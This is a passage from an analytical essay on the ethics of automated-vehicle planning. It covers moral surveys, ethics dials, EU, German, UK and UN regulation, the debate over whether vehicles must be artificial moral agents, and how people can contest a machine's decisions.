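Critics object that planning software can never determine for certain who will die, or even whether a shape is a child. Awad and colleagues agree that certainty is technologically unrealistic, but say they had to assume it to keep the project manageable. Shariff, one of the team, replied in Inside Science that small shifts in lane position raise similar trade-offs across a fleet, which he calls the statistical trolley problem. His reply doesn't show that people would make those trade-offs in the same way when each person faces only a tiny risk.

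The sample is another weakness, since people chose whether to play. Awad and colleagues point out that countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49, which would be unlikely if people had clicked at random. But an unrepresentative group can still give meaningful answers. The researchers add that their visitors probably resemble the internet users who will adopt automated vehicles first. That makes the sample more useful for selling the vehicles than for deciding how they should treat elderly pedestrians.

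Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format of the game produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. A player who thinks age should not matter still has to kill either the young group or the old one. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment instead, they overwhelmingly did. The same person might save the child if forced to choose but prefer that the software ignore age. The second preference is more useful to a designer, who can simply leave age out of the severity function.

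Even a perfect survey would not show that the majority is right. Many visitors saved executives ahead of homeless people, and nobody proposes programming vehicles to do the same. Awad and colleagues don't claim that governments should follow their data, but they say that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a vehicle kills a child in such a dilemma. This is sensible political advice, and it means that lawmakers must respond to public opinion but need not follow it.

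### Surveys about risk

In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) consider risk instead of certain death. They ask whether a vehicle should only make accidents as unlikely as possible or also consider how severe they would be. The two aims can require different positions on the road. For example, a vehicle driving between a car and a cyclist might have 4 chances in a million of hitting each of them if it stays in the middle of the gap. If it moves closer to the car, it might have 7 chances in a million of hitting the car and 2 of hitting the cyclist. The middle position has fewer expected collisions per million, 8 against 9. But if hitting the cyclist does five times as much harm as hitting the car, the middle position has more expected harm, 24 against 17.

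Krügel and Uhl tested such choices with a representative sample in Germany, using an interactive picture of the road. Participants' preferences clearly differed from simply minimising collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others. This is hopeful for the social dilemma, since it may be much easier to accept a small extra risk than to agree in advance to die.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries. Participants adjusted an automated vehicle's position in its lane. Their answers were very similar across cultures, whereas those in the Moral Machine had formed cultural clusters. Most people took both the probability and the severity of an accident into account, and cyclists answered much like everyone else.

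These surveys are about a decision that planners actually make, so they are better evidence for setting lane positions than the Moral Machine is. The designer still has choices to make, because people can agree that severity should count but disagree about how much. Respondents also lose no time when they move a picture of a car, as they would if they were waiting behind a real cyclist.

### Letting the owner choose

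If people disagree about values, each owner could choose her own. In 2017 Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", also called an ethics dial. Its settings would range from putting other people's lives first, through treating everyone alike, to putting the passengers first. The knob would accommodate moral disagreement and return to the owner some of the responsibility a driver has today, but it could also expose her to blame. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of an algorithm is responsible for the harm that follows.

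Owners can make themselves less safe if many of them turn the dial to the selfish end. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 owners, each one who moves her dial from the middle to the selfish end takes 1 unit of risk off herself and adds 2 units to the other owners, spread evenly among them. Whatever the others do, she is 1 unit safer with the selfish setting. But if all 10,000 choose it, each avoids 1 unit of risk and takes on 2 from the others, leaving everyone 1 unit worse off than if nobody had touched the dial. The philosophers Gogoll and Müller used this kind of reasoning, also in 2017, to argue for one mandatory setting.

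Real traffic is probably less fair than this example. Some of the added risk would fall on pedestrians and cyclists, who have no dial, and owners might then benefit overall at their expense. The owner's consent can't justify the arrangement, since the danger would fall mostly on other people.

A dial that runs only from the middle towards altruism would avoid this problem. An owner could accept more danger to protect others, much as some people volunteer for risky rescue work. But she could accept it only for herself, not for a child in the back seat. A robotaxi passenger doesn't own the vehicle, so a dial for owners would leave the choice with the company.

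### Settings that nobody can see

Manufacturers set the vehicle's values wherever the law and the owner do not. They have a commercial reason to favour passengers, and if doing so openly would cause an outcry, they also have a reason to keep those settings quiet.

Injury records would be slow to reveal such a setting. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each pass ten cyclists a day makes about 11 million passes a year. If one pass in 2 million seriously injures the cyclist, the fleet would injure between five and six cyclists a year. A hidden change in lane position that raised this risk by a fifth would increase that to between six and seven. Over a period in which N injuries are expected without the change, chance alone typically moves the count by about √N, and the change adds N/5. The added injuries reach twice the typical random variation only when N is 100, which would take this fleet 18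 years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

Measuring the gaps directly is much quicker. If a vehicle's distance from cyclists varies by about 30 centimetres from one pass to the next, an inspector who measures 100 passes will know the average to within a few centimetres. She could easily detect that the vehicles had started passing 10 centimetres closer to cyclists, but she couldn't tell why. The company might have made the change to protect passengers from lorries, to smooth the ride or to correct an error in its maps.

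A setting that takes effect only in emergencies is even harder to find, because ordinary driving would never trigger it. Official tests might miss it too. In 2015, investigators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a laboratory test and lower their emissions during it.

The records that regulators require help only partly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires them to record events such as the start of emergency operation, a lane change shortly before emergency operation, or a detected collision. For each event, the vehicle stores the time, its position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The required data do not include the risks that the planner calculated for each person or the weights it gave those risks. An investigator could try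 to infer the weights from the vehicle's path, as Suryana and colleagues suggest, but many sets of weights can favour the same path.

Regulators could learn more by testing the planner itself in simulation. They could run it on thousands of pairs of scenes that differ only in whether a given risk falls on the passenger or a cyclist, and count how often its choice changes. A company could still cheat by submitting software that differs from the version on the road, but that would be fraud and would leave evidence.

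### Is obeying the traffic law enough?

Manufacturers could avoid much of this suspicion by saying that their vehicles simply follow the law. Legislatures are accountable to everyone on the road, including people who will never buy an automated vehicle, and they have already settled who gives way to whom.

Lin's example of a fallen branch shows one limit of letting the law decide, because a strictly law-abiding vehicle would wait behind the branch until someone cleared it. The EU regulation requires vehicles to comply with the traffic rules of the country they are in, so national law determines whether a vehicle may cross a double line to get past.

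Germany's 2021 statute on autonomous driving offers a practical solution for a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, then suggest a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who can approve it. This works when a branch blocks the road, because the decision isn't urgent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is looser, and counts a vehicle as travelling legally if the risk of its committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The Act therefore tolerates an occasional breach but doesn't identify which breaches a vehicle should commit.

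The law also leaves most of a planner's choices open, because it mostly sets minimum standards for human drivers and relies on their judgement for the rest. In towns, German drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist. Leaving 1.5 metres and leaving 2.5 metres are both legal, but they divide the risk differently. The Waymo that hit the girl in Santa Monica was travelling well below the speed limit.

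### Rules written for automated vehicles

Lawmakers have therefore begun to write rules for the vehicles themselves. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 ethical rules in 2017, and a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020, but both are advisory. The binding texts are Germany's statute, the EU regulation and Britain's Act, and a United Nations regulation will probably join them soon.

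| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it settles | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules, 2017 | Advisory | People come before animals and property; no choosing victims by age or sex | Whether to program for fewer injuries |
| EU expert report, 2020 | Advisory | Vulnerable road users should get equal protection | How to measure and achieve it |
| German statute, 2021 | In force | No weighing of lives by personal characteristics | How to divide small risks |
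| EU regulation, 2022 | In force, amended March 2026 | The same, and no ranking of outsiders' lives below passengers' | What counts as an appropriate distance |
| UK Act, 2024 | Passed; full scheme planned for late 2027 | Safety at least equal to careful and competent human drivers | Who gets the benefit of that safety, unless the safety principles settle it |
| UN regulation | Open to objections until January 2027 | A similar standard of safety | Much of the evidence and detail |

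The government's bill, which the Bundestag published, describes the German statute as a temporary framework until the EU harmonises its rules. The statute still matters, and lawmakers amended its implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), as recently as May 2026.

The UN regulation is close to taking effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's forum for vehicle standards had approved it. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

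### Age, sex and numbers

The binding European rules are clearest about personal characteristics. When a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the EU regulation forbids it to apply "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The German statute contains almost the same rule, which goes back to the ninth of the 2017 ethics rules. Awad and colleagues observe that this rule clashes with the strong preference for saving the young that they found in the Moral Machine experiment.

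Designers still have to interpret the ban. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should also take account of how vulnerable the people involved are. A small child is more fragile than an adult because of her age, which is a personal characteristic. The most plausible reading is that a planner may use information about people to predict what will happen to them, but may not treat one person's death as worse than another's. On this reading, a vehicle may slow down near a school because children run into the road. It is much less clear whether it may use an injury curve that differs by age to choose between two pedestrians.

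Whether a vehicle should consider the number of people at risk is a harder question than whether it should consider their age. The ninth German rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The ban reflects a principle of German constitutional law. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because the state may not use innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others.

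The exception makes sense if programmers decide before anyone knows who the victims will be. A setting that lowers everyone's chance of injury is in everyone's interest, even the person it eventually harms. This reasoning doesn't justify a setting that lowers the total risk but raises it for cyclists, as in the fleet that moved away from lorries. Under the German rules, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved, which would protect someone on the pavement but perhaps not a cyclist on the road. The 2017 commission thought that nobody could write a general rule for a genuine choice between one life and another. The EU regulation also gives manufacturers no definite answer on whether a vehicle should swerve away from five pedestrians towards one, since the number of people in a group is not a personal characteristic.

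### Passengers and everyone else

The EU regulation goes further than the German ethics rules on selfish vehicles. It forbids a vehicle to put the protection of people inside it ahead of the protection of people outside, which rules out the selfish end of an ethics dial. A vehicle that puts outsiders ahead of its passengers would still comply, though buyers in the 2015 surveys would have disliked that vehicle most.

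However, the rule appears under emergency operation, and most of the risk to cyclists arises from ordinary driving. For ordinary driving, the regulation requires a vehicle to "maintain appropriate distances from other road users" and to give human life the highest priority, but quantifies neither requirement. Its test of unreasonable risk compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a human-driven vehicle. A fleet could therefore pass the test by making passengers much safer while barely reducing the risk to cyclists.

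To address this gap, the 2020 expert report recommended that vehicles behave differently around different kinds of road user, if necessary, so that pedestrians and cyclists get the same protection as everyone else. It did not call for regulators to specify the exact manoeuvre in a true dilemma. The vehicle's behaviour would be acceptable if it followed from how the vehicle always distributed risk to make roads safer and protection more equal. This seems the best approach, because it starts from the choices that vehicles make every day. But the recommendation is not binding, and equal protection could mean equal risk per trip, per kilometre or per hour.

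Britain could still turn a similar idea into law. The 2024 Act requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. The government could also use the statement to set out how the remaining risk should be distributed among different groups, but the Act doesn't require this.

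### What companies still choose

The UN regulation requires an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and not to create unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) say the regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that its vehicle is safe enough. The manufacturer must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and report problems on the road.

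A companion draft for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, takes the same approach. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft as requiring that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the vehicle aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements. As with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, somebody must first decide which dangers a careful vehicle should allow for, and under the draft the manufacturer makes the initial proposal.

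Even the most detailed European rules leave such choices open. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for unlimited sales of self-parking vehicles, while other fully automated vehicles approved under the EU's small-series scheme remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. A self-parking vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone in its path. But the manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the smallest vulnerable road user to which the vehicle must react, so an engineer at the company is the first to decide whether it must react to a crawling child or only to a standing one. The approval authority can reject a poor choice because it sets the criteria for passing the tests.

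American companies have more freedom. Sidley wrote in March 2026 that the United States had no federal regulation of this kind and would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress that February, would replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. For now, Waymo decides whether its vehicles pass a school at 15 or 17 mph where the posted limit allows both.

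## Whether such machines must be artificial moral agents

Choosing whether a vehicle passes a school at 15 or 17 mph is a moral decision, and at Waymo a person makes it. The vehicle doesn't have to make it again. An engineer could consider the children, the passengers and the traffic behind, choose 15 mph and enter only that number. The vehicle would then slow down at schools even though nothing in its software represented a child's safety.

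The vehicle with the single number makes choices that matter morally, so its designers must evaluate them, yet the vehicle itself doesn't represent moral considerations or use them to choose. People who argue for artificial moral agents often conclude that a machine must do both because its choices matter morally and its designers must evaluate them. Those two claims are hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

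The argument also needs the premise that a vehicle will meet situations its designers cannot list, and that a response fixed in advance would often be wrong in them. Someone or something would then have to weigh what is at stake on the spot, and often no human could do so in time. The argument further requires that the machine do better by weighing the considerations than by following a simple default, such as stopping and calling for help.

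### Situations that nobody listed

Scheutz defends the missing premise. He calls the world "open" because new things and events keep appearing in it, and he adds that designers have even less control over a robot that can learn. One of his examples involves a machine as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers had taken precautions, but not for a cat climbing onto it while it was standing still. When the cleaner starts moving, the frightened cat jumps down and sprains its ankle.

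Scheutz then tries to fix a robot's decision rules one at a time. The robot begins with a rule to do A in situation S. If A is wrong there, an engineer can add a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can be just as wrong, so the engineer also forbids inaction and tells the robot to choose the best remaining action. But in some situations every action is forbidden. The robot then has to compare wrongs, and its ordinary measure of a good action may not reflect how serious each wrong is.

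Adding a moral cost to that measure creates another difficulty. Scheutz describes a robot that can either carry a badly wounded person to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying her uses enough energy, waiting scores better overall, though energy clearly shouldn't decide the matter. A rulebook that ranks harm to people above energy would solve this problem, but it would also make the robot drain its battery to bring someone a sticking plaster.

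In such cases, Scheutz argues, people reason about duties, norms and values, and can later justify having broken a rule. A nurse in the same position as the disconnected home-care robot might give the painkiller and explain her decision to the supervisor afterwards. He concludes that robots need a similar kind of explicit moral reasoning.

His driving example gives the premise less support. A boy runs into the street after a ball, and a self-driving car must either hit him or swerve into an occupied parked car. The choice is hard, but designers could easily have listed it, since driving instructors warn about children chasing balls. The mourners behind the hearse are a better example, but they also show a gap in the argument. Designers who can't list every situation may not be able to list every moral consideration either, and a planner that represents harm, fault and legality is no better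 prepared for the mourners than one that represents nothing moral.

### Moral settings and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that Scheutz's reasoning applies to too many machines. If every machine that might harm its user needs moral reasoning, and harm includes the misuse of personal data, then an internet-connected fridge needs it too.

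Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between working in a morally charged setting and having a moral role. A therapy dog works among frail people in a care home. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the operator still decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will inevitably enter such settings, but see no reason to think it inevitable that people will hand moral decisions over to them.

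Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, and that an outcome isn't good just because it is inevitable. But they reply that a vehicle in an emergency, unlike Corti, has no operator with time to decide.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight co-authors, who often disagree. One of them, Fabio Fossa, argues that a machine's moral role depends on its task. If driving requires moral judgement from a person, automating it completely gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone intended it. Society can forbid fully automated cars, build them without regard to the moral side of driving, or build "morally sensitive" ones, which he prefers.

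Fossa is probably right about the role, but a morally sensitive car need not be a moral agent in the disputed sense. A vehicle that slows to 15 mph because an engineer thought about children already addresses the moral side of driving. Fossa's argument shows that designers must evaluate the vehicle's choices, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept. Alan Winfield, another co-author, sides with them on this point. He thinks that implicit ethical agents are both inevitable and welcome, but that explicit ones are avoidable.

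### Whether safety is enough

Engineers already know how to stop machines from hurting people without teaching them ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards, and people don't use chainsaws in children's nurseries. If a machine is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where it operates. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, couldn't predict its next move, but its unpredictability did no harm because it could only play Go.

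Robbins later extended this idea to vehicles, suggesting that automated ones could operate in separate zones with special signs and no human drivers, cyclists or pedestrians. Formosa and Ryan object that this could make people less safe overall, because everywhere else they would have to rely on human drivers, who are more dangerous than automated vehicles. The zones also would not remove every hard choice, since a vehicle could still break down in front of another, or an animal could get in.

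Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which a safe machine may not be enough. Someone may come to harm if the machine does nothing, one person's safety may conflict with another's, or safety may conflict with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. They think a machine may need moral agency in these cases if leaving the judgement to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

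Fossa gives a clear example of the third kind. A patient who is very weak but of sound mind decides to stop eating, and her robot carer goes on feeding her without hurting her. The robot is physically safe but is still doing something wrong. Susan and Michael Anderson point out in the same article that a robot can also be right to cause physical harm. For example, a robot looking after a child might push him over, hurting him slightly, to keep him out of the path of a speeding car.

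These examples show that "safe" is an incomplete instruction. Of the three paths past the cyclist, a vehicle told only to be safe could take path A, which has the lowest total risk, or path B, where nobody faces as much risk as the cyclist does on A. Somebody has to decide which kind of safety matters more, but an engineer can do that months in advance. Likewise, the feeding robot could follow a fixed rule to stop when a competent patient refuses food.

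That rule, however, requires the robot to recognise competence and refusal, whereas a sensor in a lift door only has to detect an obstacle. The more a safety rule depends on such facts about people, the smaller the difference between a safe machine and one that represents moral considerations.

Adam Poulsen, the article's first author, would use both kinds of design in one machine. He describes an automated wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering, out of respect for her independence, but takes back control if she is about to hit something. The safe design always has priority over the ethical decision. This priority works for the wheelchair because stopping protects everyone, but it wouldn't settle what a vehicle should do when keeping clear of the cyclist means moving closer to the lorry.

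### Public trust

Some machine ethicists hope that people will trust robots more if the robots can reason morally. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people rely on machines rather than trust them, since an owner may feel disappointed when a machine breaks but isn't betrayed by it. Public trust in the people and processes behind a robot requires openness about the software, a code of conduct for designers and certification of how they work, none of which requires a moral robot. They also find it inconsistent to argue that robots need moral reasoning because they are unpredictable, and then to promise that people will trust these robots.

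Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. Moral reasoning could reduce the first kind of trust and increase the second. They compare an ordinary bomb, which explodes unless it is faulty, with a weapon that might not attack if it detects a child. The second is harder to predict, but its reasons are easier to approve of. They conclude that trust gives no general reason for or against artificial moral agents.

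Winfield doubts that a robot's ethics would increase trust, and notes that nobody had tested this in field trials. He is more hopeful that a robot's explanations would. An elderly woman could ask her care robot what it would do if she fell, and come to trust it as its behaviour matched its answers. A pedestrian at a crossing can't question an approaching vehicle, so predictability probably matters most to her. A vehicle that stopped in a slightly different place each time, even for good moral reasons, might frighten her more than one that followed a crude rule.

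### What a machine may lack

A more basic objection is that no machine can make a moral judgement. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues report the robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey's view that machines don't care about human lives and only decide as if they did. She therefore doubts that words like "ethical" properly apply to their decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that moral judgement may require emotions, which machines don't have.

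Susan and Michael Anderson disagree, since people's feelings often lead them to act badly. They argue that an ethical robot must recognise what people feel but needs no feelings of its own. The philosopher Erica Neely, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, points out that utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics do not require an agent to be able to feel in order to act well.

Formosa and Ryan compare a human driver with an automated vehicle. Each must hit either a child or a tree, and hitting the tree would kill the occupant. The driver acts on instinct, but the vehicle may have time to weigh moral considerations. They think this could make the vehicle's decision morally better even if it feels nothing. That conclusion seems hasty, because a calculation that includes moral considerations can still weigh them badly. A driver's reflex to brake could do less harm than a calculation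 based on the wrong severity function.

Sharkey's objection has little bearing on how to build a planner. Even if she is right that no vehicle should be called a "moral agent", designers still have to decide whether a vehicle should compare the cyclist's risk with the passengers', and the cyclist is just as safe whether or not the vehicle cares about her. But calling a vehicle a moral agent could affect what happens after a crash, if it leads people to blame the vehicle.

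### Who answers for the harm

People already regard machines as partly responsible for what they do. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, which covers 36 studies, finds that people attribute partial moral agency to such agents, and that human-like behaviour is one factor that encourages this. Reiter and colleagues describe research in which people blamed an AI system, along with its developers and the company, when they thought the system had caused harm intentionally. A vehicle that could give moral reasons for hitting one person and not another would probably seem to have acted more intentionally than one that braked too late, so its manufacturer might escape some of the blame.

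Formosa and Ryan discuss the related worry of a "responsibility gap", in which a machine decides partly on its own and nobody is fully responsible for the result. They answer that the law can fill the gap by making manufacturers or owners liable. They cite a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin for a compulsory tax or insurance policy that all users of automated vehicles would pay to cover the risks they impose on others. They admit that this may not satisfy people who want someone punished. They also compare the machine to a dog, whose owner can be responsible for a bite without fully controlling the animal.

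A tax on users could compensate an injured cyclist, but it might do nothing to prevent further injuries. If every user paid the same amount, the tax would be no higher for users of a company whose vehicles passed cyclists 10 centimetres closer than its competitors' vehicles did. The tax could instead depend on each company's injury record, but with 3,000 vehicles, it could take many years for the difference to show up in the record. The comparison with a dog is also limited, because a company chooses how its planner weighs a cyclist's safety against a passenger's, while an owner doesn't choose how her dog weighs a postman's safety against her own.

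Sharkey argues that people can never pass their responsibility to a machine, because someone always takes part in creating or training it. The Andersons, on the opposite side of the dispute, want machines to make some ethical decisions, but they reach a similar conclusion about responsibility. They say that the machines lack the qualities needed for moral responsibility, and that the people who designed and built them should be blamed for unethical behaviour.

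Representing moral considerations explicitly could make it easier to find the people responsible for a vehicle's decisions. If the planning software gives equality a weight of 0.6, that number is in a file, and the company can find out who entered it and why. A company that trains a network on recorded driving may have nothing comparable to show an investigator.

### Is a planner with a fairness term a moral agent?

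Formosa and Ryan argue that the car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number is a simple explicit ethical agent. Their reasons are that its designers meant it to be ethical and not merely safe, that it represents ethics explicitly, and that it adjusts to new situations.

The car does less well on the last two than it seems to. Its software only has to compare two counts, and the appeal to happiness can stay outside the software, as the notes beside LADYBIRD's decision tree stay outside the tree. The car can handle a pair of numbers that nobody tested, but a cash machine can also pay out a sum that nobody has requested before, and Formosa and Ryan class the cash machine as implicit. Only the engineers' intention clearly separates the car from the cash machine.

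The fairness-based planner from Geisslinger and colleagues is a stronger candidate, because it can accept a higher total risk in order to spread it more equally among people. If it uses only average risk and equality, suitably weighted, it takes path B past the cyclist, but without the equality term it would take path A. The planner counts as an explicit ethical agent because it tracks a morally important quantity and chooses differently as a result, which would be true even if an engineer renamed the term "load balancing". It is a very narrow ethical agent, however, since it would still overtake the mourners.

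Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could describe the same planner as an example of safe engineering. They define artificial moral agents as robots whose moral reasoning aims to go beyond decisions about safety, and dividing risk is arguably still a decision about safety. They could also point out that people wrote the planner's formula, but people also write the formulas in chess programs, and Moor's model for an explicit ethical agent is a chess program that represents the board and works out a good move.

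This part of the dispute is therefore mostly about words, but the words would matter under the moratorium that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, which would halt the sale of robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills" while academics study the issues. A company could avoid the ban by describing its planner as risk management, while a competitor that advertised the same planner as ethical could not sell it. The ban could prevent misleading advertising, but it would not protect cyclists from a vehicle whose maker made no ethical claims.

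Alejandro Rosas, who also co-wrote the responses, offers a compromise. He thinks robots will need their own moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move around freely. Until then, he would build cars as implicit agents that follow the law, even in trolley-like dilemmas. This would give society a say in what cars do, but the law doesn't determine whether a car should take path A or path B when both are legal.

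### What researchers have built

Winfield wrote in 2019 that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes, not real-world robots such as automated cars. He therefore thought it premature to call for a halt to commercial development that had not begun. Whether he was right depends again on the definition. In the same year, Censi and colleagues described rulebooks that their company used on its self-driving cars, and such rulebooks can rank harm to people and fault in a collision. If that counts as representing moral considerations, explicit ethical agents were already in use outside the laboratory.

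Few driving systems of this kind have been tested on a real vehicle. Thornton tested her design choices on one, but Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in simulation, as Tolksdorf and colleagues did with the collective rule. Reiter and colleagues report that developers generally test prototypes in controlled settings, without the unexpected dilemmas of ordinary life. This is a serious limitation, because the best argument for artificial moral agents is that they could cope with the unexpected.

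Research on explicit agents continues. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for building them and classifies the sources of moral guidance that researchers use. These include general principles such as Kant's, rules for a particular field, predicted consequences, virtues, and examples judged by experts or the public. For driving, some researchers have used traffic laws and others the Highway Code, the British guide to road rules. *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026) provides an updated survey of implementations.

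Philosophers remain divided over whether anyone should build artificial moral agents. Reiter and colleagues examined ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that one argued for them, two argued against them and seven took neither side. A single reviewer chose the papers, partly by following citations, so the count is a poor guide to what most philosophers think.

### Driving learned from examples

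Some driving systems have no fairness term or rulebook. An end-to-end system, for example, is a neural network that learns, usually from recorded driving, to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking or into a path for the vehicle to follow.

Such a system may learn a passing gap that no driver chose. Suppose half the recorded drivers leave a cyclist 0.8 metres and the other half leave 1.6 metres. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the mean, 1.2 metres, which is below the German minimum of 1.5 metres. Averaging is more dangerous when a cyclist has fallen in the road. If half the drivers steer left around her and half steer right, the average path runs straight into her. Engineers can avoid this by training the network to predict several paths, but they still have to decide how the system should select one.

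Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data might be an explicit ethical agent. Recorded driving shows what people did but not whether they were right, so a network trained on it is at best an implicit agent. Such a network is also a problem for anyone who prefers safe design to moral agency, because engineers can't read in the software how much room the vehicle will leave when passing a cyclist and must find out by testing. They can add a separate constraint that rejects any path too close to the cyclist, but then somebody has to choose the minimum distance.

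### Language models as moral judges

Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, can discuss a traffic dilemma. Developers already use them to give moral advice and to act on people's behalf. They could help with the problem that troubled Scheutz, because they aren't limited to situations that a vehicle's designers listed. A model trained on many descriptions of funerals may well advise against overtaking the mourners, even if nobody programmed a rule about respect.

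However, a model's good answers to moral questions do not show that a vehicle using it would behave well. A written question already selects the relevant facts, whereas a vehicle has to identify them. If the perception software reports only a slow car followed by pedestrians, nothing in the model's input indicates a funeral. A question also usually lists the possible actions and allows time to consider them. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would travel 13.9 metres if its model took one second to answer, but the pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars was only 10 metres away.

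Even an excellent test score is weak evidence about rare errors. A model that gives a bad answer 3 per cent of the time would still answer 100 independent questions without a mistake about one time in twenty, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At the same error rate, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that each pass ten cyclists a day would make 900 bad decisions a day. The real rate might be higher or lower, because test questions may not resemble what happens on the road.

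The model's answer must also control what the vehicle does. A model could recommend a gap of 1.5 metres while a separate planner, which gives more weight to lost time, leaves 0.6 metres. Even a machine with sensible values can fail. Winfield's wheeled robot switched between two rescues and completed neither. People's answers can be just as misleading, as when participants in the 2015 surveys approved of vehicles that they didn't want to buy.

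A better test would put the whole vehicle on a track or in a realistic simulation and measure what it does. An inspector could compare the gap it leaves with the gap the model recommended, then change irrelevant details, such as the colour of the cyclist's jacket, to see whether the gap changes. This would still cover only situations the inspector had thought of.

### Contesting a machine's decision

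Since no test can cover everything, the people a machine affects need a way to challenge its decisions. Aijaz's *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* proposes five grounds for doing so. A challenge is ethical if the machine broke a moral or legal standard, and epistemological if it relied on false, incomplete or biased information. A third ground is the machine's failure to explain its decision. A challenge is empirical if the machine assessed the situation correctly but still produced a bad result. The fifth ground, which Aijaz calls evaluative and considers the most important, applies when people can't give the machine feedback, intervene or override it.

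The Uber crash in Tempe shows how these grounds separate complaints that people might otherwise confuse. Elaine Herzberg's family could have objected on epistemological grounds that the software kept misclassifying her and discarding its record of her earlier movement. An ethical objection could have been that the software gave less protection to people crossing away from a crosswalk. The one-second pause before emergency braking worked as Uber intended, so an objection to it would also have been ethical, and better sensors would not have resolved that objection.

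The evaluative ground is harder to apply to a vehicle. If it requires a human to be able to override every decision as it happens, no automated vehicle can meet it in an emergency, because there is no time to intervene. It makes more sense to require that people can stop a fleet or change its settings afterwards. Austin's school district tried something similar when it asked Waymo to keep its vehicles away while pupils were getting on and off buses. The company refused, so being able to complain is not enough unless somebody has the power to act on the complaint.

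Aijaz also asks whether a decision affects an individual, the people around her, a society or the whole world, and at what stage of the product's development the challenge comes. The paper writes the resulting challenge as

P ∩ E ∩ S ⇒ C

where P is the stage, E the ground, S the sphere of influence and C the challenge. Taken literally, this intersection would be empty, since a stage of development is never also a ground for complaint. The formula works better as a reminder to specify all three. The person making the challenge also assigns numbers to them by her own judgement, so two people could score the same crash very differently.

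Aijaz acknowledges that challenges usually come only after a product is in use, and that a machine may make millions of decisions about individuals before anyone contests them. A problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a whole community. This is a serious weakness for cyclists, because each experiences only a few slightly closer passes and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

The framework assumes that artificial moral agents are black boxes whose decisions even experts can hardly explain. This is true of many learned systems but not of a rulebook, where a cyclist's lawyer could ask why avoiding delay ranks above leaving a safe gap. Explicit moral rules are therefore useful whether or not machines can judge well in new situations, because they give outsiders something definite to object to, provided that the law makes the company disclose them.
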